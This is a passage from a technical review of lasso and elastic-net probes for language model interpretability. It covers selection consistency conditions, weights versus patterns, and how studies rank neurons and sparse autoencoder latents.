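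The contrast between the total and the differences is sharper in larger groups. If q features all have correlation ρ with each other, the eigenvalue for their total is 1 + (q − 1)ρ, and the eigenvalue for each of the q − 1 independent differences among them is 1 − ρ. For ten features with a correlation of 0.95, ridge at λ₂ = 0.5 keeps 95% of a signal carried equally by all ten and 9% of any signal carried by differences among them.

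The data therefore determine a group's total far better than how it is divided among the features. The squared penalty settles most of that division, and Zou and Hastie note that this penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the coefficients. The near-equal split among close copies thus mostly reflects the prior. The total is more trustworthy, but a small total does not show that a group is irrelevant, because the true total is zero for opposed features.

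### When a penalised fit finds the true predictors

The idle-feature example raises the question of when a penalised regression can tell relevant predictors from irrelevant ones. Zhao and Yu (2006) answered this for the lasso in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. They assumed a linear model in which only some predictors have nonzero true coefficients, and asked when the lasso correctly identifies which coefficients are zero and the signs of the rest, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows.

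Let S be the set of relevant predictors, T the set of irrelevant ones, and s the vector of signs of the true coefficients. Write R_SS for the correlations within S and R_TS for those between T and S. The irrepresentable condition requires every entry of

|R_TS R_SS⁻¹ s|

to be less than 1. Each row of R_TS R_SS⁻¹ contains the coefficients from a regression of one irrelevant predictor on all the relevant ones. The condition fails when the relevant predictors can reproduce too much of an irrelevant one. Zhao and Yu proved that it is necessary, and that a slightly stricter version, with a fixed margin below 1, is sufficient.

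When only one feature is relevant, the expression is the correlation between that feature and the idle one. At 0.95 the condition holds, so the lasso will select the right feature given enough data. But the margin is only 0.05, and Zhao and Yu's bound on the probability of success weakens as the margin shrinks.

The condition can fail even when no two predictors are highly correlated, so a researcher who looks only for highly correlated pairs would miss some failures. Zhao and Yu generated two independent relevant predictors and a third, irrelevant one, x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e, where e is noise. The correlation of x₃ with each of the others is only 0.67. When the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the expression is ⅔ + ⅔ = 1.33 and the condition fails. In this case, with 1,000 observations, the lasso picked x₃ first and never dropped it. When the coefficients are −2 and 3, the two terms cancel, the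 condition holds, and a suitable penalty removes x₃.

The condition also becomes hard to meet as the number of relevant predictors grows. It is guaranteed to hold if no correlation exceeds c/(2q − 1) in absolute value, where q is the number of relevant predictors and c is some constant below 1. For ten relevant predictors, that limit is at most about 0.05. Zhao and Yu also drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes. When half the predictors were relevant, 34% of the matrices met the condition with 8 predictors and 1.3% with 32. With 256 predictors, 19.5% met it when 32 were relevant and none did when 64 were. Real activations do not follow this random distribution, but a probe on a language model layer usually has more predictors than any of these problems.

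The elastic net has its own version of the condition. Yuan and Lin derived it for a fixed number of predictors, and Jia and Yu (2010), in *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p≫n*, extended the analysis to cases with many more predictors than observations. Zhu, Adjakossa and colleagues (2021), in *Sign Consistency of the Generalized Elastic Net Estimator*, write it out. For standardised columns of length 1, it requires every entry of

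|R_TS (R_SS + λ₂I)⁻¹ (s + (2λ₂/λ₁)β*)|

to stay below 1 by a fixed margin, where I is the identity matrix and β* holds the true coefficients of the relevant predictors. At λ₂ = 0 this is the lasso condition. The new term (2λ₂/λ₁)β* reflects the extra shrinkage of the relevant coefficients, which leaves more of the response unexplained and gives correlated irrelevant predictors something to pick up.

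For the idle feature, the expression is 0.95(1 + 2λ₂/λ₁)/(1 + λ₂). At λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5 it equals 3.8, so the elastic net keeps the idle feature. There are two ways to get rid of it:

- Lower λ₂ to about 0.006. The grouping theorem's bound on the gap between the coefficients is then about 54, which guarantees nothing.
- Raise λ₁ to about 1.73. The relevant feature's naïve coefficient then falls from its true value of 1 to 0.09.

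In this example no choice of penalties gives both a useful grouping guarantee and an accurate coefficient on the relevant feature alone.

Jia and Yu found settings where the elastic net selects the true model and the lasso cannot, but they also report, based on examples, that when the lasso fails, the elastic net very likely fails too. Both fail in Zhao and Yu's three-predictor example. Without noise, and with columns of length 1, the elastic net can exclude the irrelevant predictor x₃ only if λ₁ exceeds 6.7, but it has already dropped the relevant predictor x₁ at λ₁ = 4.

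Zhu and colleagues simulated a harder problem, in which neither condition held. The correlations were 0.3 among the relevant predictors, 0.5 between relevant and irrelevant ones, and 0.7 among the irrelevant ones. At its best penalty setting, the elastic net selected all the relevant predictors and some irrelevant ones. Their own method, which first transforms the columns to remove the correlations, selected fewer irrelevant ones.

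Some of this tension comes from the choice of penalty. Ahsen and Vidyasagar (2014), in *SGL and CLOT Algorithms Exhibit Both Near-Ideal Behavior and Grouping Effect*, describe the lasso as having near-ideal behaviour without the grouping effect, and the elastic net as the reverse. "Near-ideal" means, roughly, that the estimation error is within a constant factor of what a method would achieve if it knew the relevant predictors in advance. Their alternative, CLOT, combines two penalties and has both properties. It was more accurate than the elastic net in 105 of 116 regressions that predicted how lung cancer cell lines respond to chemical compounds. However, near-ideal behaviour concerns the error across all the coefficients together, so it does not show which of two nearly identical features matters.

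### Weights and patterns

Even a correctly estimated coefficient does not necessarily show that the feature carries the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using brain recordings in which each predictor is a measurement channel.

In the simplest example, the first channel records a signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d. The second records only the distractor, x₂ = d. The best linear classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second channel contains none of the signal, yet its weight has the same magnitude as the first channel's. Statisticians call the second channel a suppressor variable, meaning a predictor that improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another predictor.

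A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In a second example, two classes have different averages on the first channel but the same average on the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

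Haufe and Meinecke's group therefore distinguish a classifier's weights w from the pattern a that the signal leaves in the data. The weights specify how to combine the features in order to extract the signal. The pattern records how strongly each feature varies with the extracted signal. For a single output ŝ = wᵀx, the conversion is

a = Σₓw / var(ŝ),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the heartbeat example, let s have variance 1 and d have variance v, independently of s. The rows of Σₓ are then (1 + v, v) and (v, v). Multiplying by w = (1, −1) gives a = (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal.

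Patterns do not solve the problem of the idle feature. For y = x₁, the pattern is (1, 0.95) because the idle feature carries almost all of the signal, even though the AI system does not use it. Unlike the idle feature, a suppressor carries no signal, but the probe uses it. Neither the weights nor the pattern can establish which features the AI system uses.

The squared penalty affects suppressors much as it affects opposed features. If the distractor in the heartbeat example has about 9.3 times the variance of the signal, the two channels have a correlation of 0.95. On standardised columns, with the signal scaled to length 1, the least-squares coefficients are 3.20 and −3.04. At λ₂ = 0.5 and λ₁ = 0, they shrink to 0.35 and −0.22, and the correlation between the fitted values and the signal drops from 1 to 0.70. A lasso penalty of λ₁ = 0.32 removes the suppressor but lowers that correlation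 to 0.31, the same as for the first channel alone. The penalty can make the coefficients easier to read, but in this example the fit loses most of its accuracy.

When λ₂ is very large, the rescaled elastic net approaches univariate soft thresholding, which ignores the correlations between predictors. Its coefficients then approach the pattern for a least-squares fit, apart from the lasso threshold and the scaling of the columns. Intermediate values of λ₂ give coefficients that mix weights and patterns and have no simple interpretation as either.

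Haufe and colleagues tested how well weights and patterns recover a known signal in simulated recordings with 64 channels and 1,000 observations. Over 100 data sets, they compared each estimate with the true pattern:

| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
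| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Patterns computed from any of the three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Both penalties brought the weights closer to the truth, but all three sets of weights were large in a corner of the simulated grid that contained only the distractor. Each channel's covariance with the label did as well as the patterns, but its correlation did worse because a strong distractor raises the channel's variance, which lowers the correlation. An elastic net with a very large λ₂ on standardised columns has the same weakness.

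The same gap appears in probes of language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained ridge-penalised logistic probes on activations from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step, copied them one at a time into a run where it had to answer directly, and noted whether the answer was correct. The probes predicted this outcome from the copied activations.

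Across 150 probes, the median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the average activations of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose each ridge penalty by cross-validation, so choosing a penalty for good prediction evidently does not bring the weights close to the pattern.

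The difficulty extends beyond linear probes. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list widely used attribution methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, that give suppressors nonzero importance. They also point out that the meaning of weights depends on the data. The same weights that cancel noise between correlated features would combine separate pieces of information if the features were independent.

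*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) traces the problem to causal structure. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast both raise glucose, but the breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. But among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes, because the meal explains more of their reading. A model that predicts diabetes from both measurements will therefore give carbohydrates a negative weight. A reader who doesn't know the causal structure could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

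Looking at one feature at a time avoids this error, but Martin and Haufe argue that it is not enough either, because features can be informative only in combination. The opposed features are a linear example. Each has a correlation of only 0.16 in absolute value with the response, but together they determine it completely.

### The case for spreading credit

An argument for grouping is that a lasso probe also misattributes credit, and less predictably. When noise swaps the idle and relevant features' correlations with the response, the lasso moves all the credit from one feature to the other, while the elastic net's coefficients only change from (0.443, 0.353) to (0.353, 0.443). A researcher who repeats the study on new texts will get nearly the same elastic-net coefficients but may get a completely different lasso model.

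*A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) describes this loss of stability under correlation as a known weakness of the lasso. A common response is stability selection, in which the researcher fits the lasso to many random subsamples and keeps the predictors it selects most often. Correlation undermines this procedure too. According to *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025), Faletto and Bien proved that when two highly correlated predictors are equally relevant and a third is less relevant, the selection frequency of each of the first two tends to one half as the sample grows, while that of the third tends to 1. The procedure then ranks the least relevant predictor first, and a cut-off above one half discards the other two. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) reports that stability selection can yield few stable features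 and poor predictions when correlations are high.

Grouping also makes the elastic net more likely than the lasso to keep the feature that drives a behaviour on the list of candidates. The lasso may drop that feature and keep a near-copy that has no effect on the behaviour. A researcher who ablates only the near-copy will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the probe found nothing. Each unnecessary candidate takes one more experiment to rule out, but a researcher may never test a feature that is missing from the list.

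This defence supports using the elastic net to list candidates, but not to divide credit among them. With 100 texts and noise as strong as the signal, the gap between the two coefficients in the idle-feature example has a standard deviation of 0.63 under least squares and 0.06 under the ridge part of the elastic net. The true gap is 1, which least squares estimates correctly on average, while the elastic net's estimates cluster around 0.09. The added stability also does not help to identify the relevant feature. The elastic net ranks the idle feature first in the same 6% of samples as least squares, because in both methods the order depends only on which feature has the higher correlation with the response.

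The gain in stability also depends on how strong the correlation and the penalty are. Researchers had proposed the elastic net as a remedy for split selection frequencies, but *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (2024) found that the problem persisted. Its simulated data had 50 observations, 500 predictors and two small groups with correlations of 0.8. At that correlation, the grouping theorem allows naïve coefficients to differ by up to 0.63|y|/λ₂, a gap large enough for one member of a group to enter the model without the others.

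## Ranking neurons in language models with the elastic net

Researchers first used the elastic net on language models to rank neurons. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained elastic-net probes on a translation model and a language model, then used the coefficients to rank the neurons by their importance for a linguistic property, such as part of speech. They chose the penalty for its grouping effect because they expected a network to contain both single specialised neurons and groups of correlated ones. The lasso part was meant to pick out the specialised neurons, and the squared part to keep the correlated groups, since the lasso alone would have kept only one neuron from each group.

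### From coefficients to a ranking

The models were recurrent networks, a design that transformers have since displaced, and the translation model's encoder had about 2,000 neurons. For each word in 20,000 sentences, Dalvi and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations and the word's tag. The probe has one coefficient for each pair of a neuron and a tag, and its training minimises

−Σ log P(tag | activations) + λ₁|θ|₁ + λ₂|θ|²,

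where θ holds all the coefficients. The ranking then takes four steps:

1. For each tag, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their coefficients.
2. Take the top neurons whose absolute coefficients together make up p% of the tag's total, starting with a small p.
3. Pool these neurons over all tags and append the new ones to the ranking.
4. Raise p and repeat until it reaches 100.

NeuroX, the toolkit that contains the code, raises p by one percentage point at a time by default. The order of neurons added in the same step is arbitrary.

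The more the elastic net spreads weight over a group of correlated neurons, the lower they rank by coefficient size. If five nearly identical neurons share a total weight of 1.0 equally, each has a coefficient of 0.2 and ranks below a lone neuron with a coefficient of 0.25. The lasso might instead give the whole weight to one of the five, which would then rank first.

To set the penalties, Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 1 for each of λ₁ and λ₂ on English part-of-speech tags. Without a penalty, the probe was 94.01% accurate. They chose 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.40%, and used this setting in all their experiments. With λ₁ at that value, raising λ₂ from 0 to 0.00001 lowered the accuracy from 93.41% to 93.40%. These accuracies cannot show whether grouping took place, because neurons with nearly identical activations can divide their joint weight in almost any way without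 changing the predictions.

### Keeping only the top or bottom neurons

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. First, they zeroed all activations except those of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked neurons and measured the accuracy of the probe they had already trained. Second, they trained a new probe on the selected neurons alone. The table gives the accuracy on English part-of-speech tagging, in per cent.

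| Model and test | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, same probe | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| Translation, new probe | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Language model, same probe | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 72.4 | 24.7 |
| Language model, new probe | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 | 89.4 | 79.2 |

The original probe reached only 15.8% accuracy using the bottom tenth of the translation model's neurons. This follows almost directly from the ranking, which puts neurons at the bottom because the probe gives them tiny coefficients. A new probe trained on the same neurons reached 80.6%. They therefore carried much of the information, but the original probe gave them little weight because other neurons carried the same information.

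In the earlier example of two predictors with a correlation of 0.95, the lasso gave them coefficients of 0.70 and 0. If a researcher removes the first predictor without refitting, the model loses all its predictive power. Refitting the lasso to the second predictor alone gives it a coefficient of 0.60. A low rank therefore shows that a neuron was dispensable given the others, but it may still be a near-copy of the top-ranked neuron.

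The 80.6% could have explanations other than near-copies. The bottom tenth contains about 200 neurons, and many weak but different signals can add up to a good prediction. The probe may also rely partly on the identity of individual words, since a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag is right 91.6% of the time. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with complete grouping, because a penalty that raised every near-copy of an important neuron to the top of the list would have left less information at the bottom for the new probe to use.

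Averaged over all properties, new probes trained on the top tenth of neurons beat those trained on the bottom tenth by 12.8 percentage points in the translation model and by 25.5 points in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the translation model distributes information more widely, but they note that its encoder processed text in both directions while the language model processed it in only one, which could also explain the difference.

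The number of neurons that made up 25% of a tag's total weight was only a couple for months of the year, but several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. These counts depend partly on the penalty, since a stronger squared penalty spreads the same weight over more neurons.

### Importance for the model's own task

A ranking for part of speech may not identify the neurons that matter for translation. Dalvi and colleagues compared it with a second ranking that uses no labels. They trained three models of the same design on different thirds of the data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. This cross-model ranking is based on the idea that independently trained networks will all learn whatever the task requires.

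Ablating the top 50 neurons of the cross-model ranking lowered the translation model's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Ablating neurons in the order of the elastic-net ranking harmed translation less than following the cross-model ranking from the top, but more than following it from the bottom. The neurons that best predict parts of speech thus have some role in translation, but translation depends more on other neurons.

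### An automatic choice of penalty

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to four larger networks, including the early transformers BERT and XLNet. They found choosing the penalties by hand "cumbersome and error-prone" and replaced it with a search that maximises

0.5(A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5(A_none − A_penalised).

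The first difference is between the probe's accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons and its accuracy with only the bottom 20%. The second is the accuracy lost to the penalties. The search chose λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01 for part-of-speech tags in BERT, and λ₁ = 0.00001 and λ₂ = 0.000001 for a harder syntactic task. No term in the formula measures whether correlated neurons get similar coefficients. If anything, the first difference favours penalties that concentrate the weight in a few neurons.

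The rankings identified useful subsets of neurons. In BERT, the original probe labelled parts of speech with 90.2% accuracy using the top 20% of neurons, 28.5% using a random 20% and 16.9% using the bottom 20%. A new probe trained on the top 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons reached 95.9%, compared with 96.0% using all of them. A similar result on the syntactic task took 1,500 neurons.

### Measured redundancy among neurons

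Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured correlation between neurons most directly, in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They recorded the activations of every neuron in BERT and XLNet on about 44,000 tokens and computed the correlation of every pair. They then clustered the neurons, using 1 − |correlation| as the distance, and kept one random neuron from each cluster. With a distance threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without lowering the average accuracy of probes for a range of language tasks.

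The neurons counted in these percentages are often far from near-duplicates. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to an absolute correlation of only 0.3, so a cluster can contain neurons that are only loosely related. At a stricter distance threshold of 0.3, or a correlation of 0.7, about 95% of the clusters drew their neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers. The inputs to a probe fitted to one layer will therefore contain much of this correlation. But even a correlation of 0.7 is far too low for the grouping theorem to give a useful guarantee when the penalty is weak.

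The same study ranked neurons with an elastic net, again with both penalties at 0.00001. For part-of-speech tags, the top 290 neurons in BERT were enough to keep at least 97% of the full accuracy. To make classifiers faster, the researchers first removed correlated neurons by clustering and then ranked the rest. Clustering first makes sense for saving computation, but it removes most of the groups that the squared penalty was supposed to keep.

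### How far ranking methods agree

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ranking methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three transformers with 12 layers of 768 neurons each. Three of the methods were probes with a lasso, a ridge or an elastic-net penalty, with λ₁ and λ₂ set to 0.01 wherever they applied. A fourth probe fitted a normal distribution to the activations and added neurons one at a time. The other two methods used no probe. One measured how often a neuron's high activations coincided with a property, and the other, Probeless, scored a neuron by the difference between its average activations on words with and without the property.

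Fan and colleagues had no list of correct neurons to compare with, and they considered probe accuracy a poor substitute. In their tests on balanced yes-or-no labels, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen BERT neurons was 81% accurate, and one trained on 100 was 92% accurate. They therefore measured how well each method agreed with the others, by computing the overlap between its top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and a ranking pooled from the other methods. The table shows the average scores for part-of-speech tags at a middle layer and at the last layer. A random ranking scored about 0.02.

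| Method | BERT, layer 6 | BERT, layer 12 | RoBERTa, layer 6 | RoBERTa, layer 12 | XLM-R, layer 6 | XLM-R, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.495 | 0.380 | 0.531 | 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.453 | 0.350 | 0.471 | 0.267 |
| Ridge | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.455 |
| Probeless | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.497 |

The elastic net behaved much more like the lasso than like ridge. In BERT, the elastic net and the lasso shared up to 64% of their top neurons, while ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. At the last layer, the agreement scores of the elastic net and the lasso fell in all three models. Fan and colleagues attribute this to highly correlated neurons in that layer. They infer this partly from ridge's good scores there in RoBERTa and XLM-R.

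If they are right, the squared penalty did little to limit the drop in the elastic net's score in BERT, which was 0.153, compared with 0.150 for the lasso. The penalty may have helped somewhat in XLM-R, where the elastic net kept a score of 0.373 and the lasso dropped to 0.267.

Agreement scores are also lower when methods select different neurons from the same correlated group, even if those neurons are interchangeable for the prediction. And methods can agree because they share a bias. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" that lowers the score of a method that finds different neurons.

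### Checking the bound at the published penalties

The logistic version of the grouping theorem shows whether these penalties were strong enough to force correlated neurons together. The published formulas use λ₂|θ|² without a factor of ½, so for standardised columns and an averaged loss, the coefficients of two neurons for the same label satisfy

|θᵢ − θⱼ| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ))/(2λ₂).

The next table compares this bound with the largest gap that the fitting criterion allows between any two neurons, whatever their correlation. The gap is limited because a two-label probe with all coefficients at zero has an average loss of at most ln 2, or about 0.693. If the penalties in the fitted probe added up to more than that, the all-zero probe would have been better.

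| λ₁ = λ₂ | Bound on the gap at ρ = 0.95 | Largest gap possible for any two neurons | Correlation needed for a gap of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 0.999998 |
| 0.00001 | 15,811 | 371 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹² |

At both settings, the bound for neurons with a correlation of 0.95 is larger than any gap the probe could have, so it rules out no possible gap. Even a coefficient of 15.8 would be absurdly large, since a one-standard-deviation increase in the neuron's activation would multiply the odds of the label by about seven million. The conclusion is the same for probes with more labels. With 44 part-of-speech tags, the limit rises from 371 to about 869.

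For a well-fitting probe, with a root mean square residual of 0.2, the bound falls to 3.2 at penalties of 0.01 and to 3,162 at penalties of 0.00001. A bound of 3.2 excludes some extreme cases, but one neuron could still multiply the odds by 24 per standard deviation while its near-copy has a coefficient of zero.

The published formulas weaken the guarantee further because they sum the loss over all words, which would multiply the bound by the number of training words. NeuroX averages the loss, but it penalises |θ|, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, rather than |θ|². The same derivation then gives a bound of |θ|√(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, which is 31.6|θ| at ρ = 0.95 and λ₂ = 0.01. Two coefficients can never differ by more than √2|θ|, or 1.41|θ|, so this bound also adds no constraint.

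The formulas also explain why the elastic net resembled the lasso in Fan and colleagues' comparison. The lasso penalty pulls each coefficient toward zero with strength λ₁, whatever the coefficient's size, while the squared penalty pulls with strength 2λ₂|θᵢ|. When λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the lasso pull is stronger for every coefficient below 0.5 in absolute value, and if the squared penalty is replaced by NeuroX's unsquared one, the lasso pull is never the weaker of the two.

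A much larger λ₂ would not have been a practical remedy. Limiting the gap to 0.1 at ρ = 0.95 would require a λ₂ of about 1.6. In Dalvi and colleagues' grid, a λ₂ of 0.1 without any lasso penalty already lowered accuracy to 80.5%, and a λ₂ of 1 lowered it to 14.3%. The comparison is rough because it assumes standardised activations, and their description of the method does not mention standardisation. *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022), which later used elastic-net probes, did standardise activations, on the grounds that this gives better rankings.

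Correlated neurons may still have received similar coefficients in these experiments because of the training procedure. The theorem describes the exact minimum of the criterion, whereas NeuroX by default stops training after ten passes through the data. At every step, the prediction loss contributes the same update to the coefficients of two identical neurons, so if those coefficients start out small and random, they end up close together even without a squared penalty. Any grouping in the published rankings could therefore come from training, and the amount of grouping cannot be determined from the reported accuracies and overlaps.

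### Interventions and a ranking without a probe

Fan and colleagues took Probeless from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, in which Antverg and Belinkov (2021) made two objections to the usual method. First, researchers judged a ranking by the accuracy of the same kind of probe that had produced it, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. In some of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer that Antverg and Belinkov tested, one type of probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking. Second, probe accuracy measures what the activations encode, whether or not the model uses it.

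Antverg and Belinkov also changed the elastic-net ranking, sorting neurons by their average absolute coefficient over all labels instead of pooling the top neurons of each label. Pooling gives each label about the same number of places in the ranking. If ten neurons matter for label A and only two for label B, the first ten places go to five neurons for each label, so three irrelevant neurons rank above five relevant ones.

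Probeless ranks neurons without fitting a model. For an attribute with two values, such as singular and plural, it ranks neurons by the absolute difference between their average activations for the two values. With more values, it adds up the differences over all pairs. A neuron's score does not depend on which others are included, so near-copies on the same scale get similar scores without any regression penalty. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, Probeless ranks neurons by pattern instead of by weight.

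To find out which neurons a model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed activations in a multilingual version of BERT and examined the words it then predicted. They could ablate (set to zero) about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output, whichever ranking they followed. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words or punctuation. In some cases, ablating neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than starting from the top.

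The second intervention moved the selected neurons towards their average activations for a different attribute value, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. It succeeded if the model kept the word but changed its form, for example from "makes" to "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons succeeded in 37% of predictions, while ablating the same 50 never changed the form this way. The table gives success rates at the point where adding more neurons stopped increasing them, with the number of neurons in brackets.

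| Attribute, last layer | Elastic-net ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 35% (60) |

Probeless usually reached a higher success rate with fewer neurons in multilingual BERT, and Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons that the model uses. But the test favours Probeless, because the test shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between two averages. Probeless ranks neurons by the same difference, so its top neurons move furthest. The results were more even in XLM-R, and for English tense in its middle layer, the elastic-net ranking succeeded in 34% of predictions, compared with 9% for Probeless.

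### Later methods

Researchers still use sparse probes to select neurons, but often without the squared penalty. *H-Neurons* (2025) trained logistic probes with a lasso penalty to find neurons associated with hallucination, meaning false statements by a language model. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined the claim and found that the selected neurons did predict hallucination, and that suppressing them changed the models' accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the lasso had picked representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, which is the weakness the elastic net was meant to fix in 2018, and no neuron was selected for all three question-answering data sets. The study therefore rejects the stronger claim that these particular neurons uniquely encode hallucination.

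Other recent rankings do not use a probe. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for language-specific neurons by measuring how much each neuron's activation distributions for different languages overlap. A successor to the cross-model approach, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), pairs neurons from two independently trained models when each is the other's most highly correlated counterpart.

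A larger change is to find groups of neurons and test them by intervention, instead of ranking single neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted next word by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the word's log-probability. They then linked neurons that unusually often ranked among the five most influential in their layers on the same prompts, and searched the resulting network for tightly linked communities. This method groups neurons that influence the same predictions, whereas the elastic net groups neurons whose activations correlate, whether or not they influence any prediction.

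One community consists of six neurons in six different layers, which together promote words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of removing neurons by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing all six gave a median of 4.99. In another test, they kept these six and four others that rank among the most influential neurons on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the six layers. The median was only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, but removing several at once began to disrupt the prediction, a pattern they call redundant voting. An ablation study that tested the neurons one at a time would therefore have missed that the group is necessary for the behaviour.

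The method explains only part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, a community of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, and on 3.3% for that of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. On the other prompts, there may be no small set of neurons that carries out the computation, or the search may have missed it.

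## Penalised classifiers on sparse autoencoder latents

Researchers who probe SAE latents face the same choice of penalty as those who rank neurons, but their design matrices are sparse because each latent is zero on most tokens. Two latents can therefore be highly correlated only if they fire on largely the same tokens.

### How often latents fire together

Most pairs of latents are almost uncorrelated. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large and recorded which latents fired on each of 35 million tokens. For each of the roughly 209 million pairs, Levinson computed φ, the correlation between the two latents' yes-or-no firing records. The mean absolute value of φ was 0.00227. But grouping matters for strongly correlated pairs, and a few of these would barely change the mean. If the latents formed 10,240 identical pairs, those pairs would add only about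 0.00005 to it.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom searched for latents that fire together in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. In GPT-2 Small, the number of latents active on a token levelled off at about 30 as the SAEs grew wider. Most latents fired independently, but a small fraction formed clusters whose members fired together more often than they would by chance. Wider SAEs had fewer and smaller clusters.

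One cluster in Gemma-2-2b contains a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of". Both are active on phrases in between, and the balance shifts from the first to the second between "many of" and "almost all of". The correlation of such a pair depends heavily on the probing data. If the two latents have activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) on three tokens from these phrases, their correlation is −1. Adding nine tokens on which neither latent fires raises it to 0.64. A squared penalty therefore pulls the two coefficients towards opposite values in the smaller data set and towards equal values in the larger one.

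Latents can fire together for several reasons. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* distinguishes latents that jointly represent one concept from latents for separate concepts that often appear in the same texts. A latent that fires almost everywhere also fires with all the others.

In a probing data set, the label is another source of correlation between latents. If two latents each fire on 60% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, independently within each class, their correlation over a balanced data set is 0.27. Latents for nested concepts can be similarly correlated. If a latent for dogs fires on 1% of tokens and a latent for golden retrievers fires on a tenth of those, the correlation between their firings is 0.31. Both values are far below the near-perfect correlation that the grouping theorem requires when the penalty is weak.

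### Lasso probes on a shortlist of latents

An SAE can have over a million latents, so researchers usually draw up a shortlist before they fit a classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used this procedure:

1. Run each prompt through the language model and record the latents' activations at the last token.
2. For each latent, compute the difference between its average activations on positive and negative examples. Keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest absolute differences.
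3. Fit a logistic probe with a lasso penalty to these latents, and choose the strength of the penalty on validation data.

The shortlist treats each latent separately, so near-copies on the same scale enter it together. The lasso then tends to keep only one of them.

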